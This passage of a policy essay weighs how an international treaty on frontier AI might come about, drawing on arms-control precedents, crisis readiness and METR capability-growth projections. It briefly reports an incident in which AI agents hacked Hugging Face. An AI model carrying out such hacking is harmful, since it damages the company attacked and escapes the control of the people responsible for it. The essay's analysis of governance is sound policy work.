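These figures depend on assumed payoffs and should not be taken literally, but they show why a long pause is difficult. In one well-known proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race and then pause from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's main example, or limits on making new chips. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such limits.

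This route needs an adviser a president trusts and technical officials who can design inspections that protect secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) urges AI researchers to develop verification tools, among other work. Researchers can volunteer for that, but they cannot appoint themselves as presidential advisers, and Meselson's friendship with Kissinger was partly luck.

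### Readiness for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, and that governments should prepare for one now. They recommend drafting agreements in separate parts, so officials can choose the ones that suit the emergency. They also recommend agreeing on red lines beforehand, giving public AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, and setting up ways to shut models down.

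Governments adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which has been cited as a shock that produced binding rules Cold War tensions had blocked. The conventions required countries to warn and help each other after an accident but put no limits on reactors. An AI crisis could likewise produce better warnings first and limits much later, if at all.

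Their best example of a text prepared in advance is the 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments supported an agreement. But no sudden disaster preceded the agreement, so it is better evidence for drafting early than for waiting for a crisis.

The COVID-19 pandemic is their counterexample. It was urgent and reached every country, but it produced little lasting international machinery. Governments argued about where the virus came from, experts became politically suspect, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. From this and two more successful cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting rules if:

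- the problem is undeniable;
- all the major powers suffer about equally;
- the experts in the field already have public trust;
- an existing institution can coordinate the response.

The hacking of Hugging Face by AI agents was a small test of this theory, and no government accepted a binding limit in response. The incident hurt one company and killed nobody, so it met few of the four conditions.

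Relying on a crisis is risky because it would have to be bad enough to change governments' minds but mild enough to recover from, and nobody can arrange that. People could also blame a rival country. If Americans blamed a Chinese model for a disaster, Congress might well demand faster American development rather than a treaty.

This route needs people who will draft a treaty no government has requested, and officials who know how to use it when an opportunity arises. Bob Mathews, the scientist behind Evans's chemical weapons text, is the closest precedent, though he worked on a treaty governments were already negotiating. The same work would help the other two routes. A middle-sized government could pay for a complete draft and for practice inspections at its own data centres without waiting for the United States or China.

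### A timing example

The third premise is that advocates have enough time. One way to test this is to apply the earlier intervals to AI, again counting from the first joint public act. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which, like the scientists' 1967 petition, did not ask for a treaty.

| Precedent | Advocacy to signature | AI treaty signed | Signature to entry into force | AI treaty in force |
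|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest: Convention on Cluster Munitions | 5 years 1 month | June 2028 | 1 year 8 months | February 2030 |
| Longest: CWC | 25 years 11 months | April 2049 | 4 years 3 months | July 2053 |

AI is changing much faster than that. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

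If the time horizon kept growing at this pace from November 2026, it would double a little more than five times by June 2028, to about 1,050 hours, or half a year of full-time work. By February 2030 it would be about 49,000 hours, or roughly 25 working years. So even a treaty completed as quickly as the fastest precedent would take effect on models very different from those its negotiators had studied.

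The critical change, AI that can fully take over its own improvement, could come well before any of the dates in the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's findings at Anthropic, where capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts such AI less than a year away.

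The seven treaties in the historical comparison were all concluded, so their intervals are not a forecast and cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI treaty is. If the count starts instead from the September 2025 call for red lines, the earliest signature moves to October 2030. An interval measured from the first government sponsor has not begun, because no government has proposed binding limits on frontier AI or offered to host talks on them.

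The trend in AI is no safer to extend. If the same doubling continued to April 2049, the time horizon would be about seven billion times the age of the universe, so the doubling must slow down or lose its meaning at some point. Progress in AI also affects progress towards a treaty, and vice versa. More capable models could frighten governments into an agreement or make them less willing to give up an advantage.

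The example suggests that negotiators of an AI treaty would need a way to change its limits without asking every state to ratify it again. The CWC's parties used such a process when they added Novichok agents to the treaty's list of chemicals. The final negotiations could still be quick. Negotiators agreed on the 1963 test ban 23 days after Khrushchev proposed leaving out underground tests.
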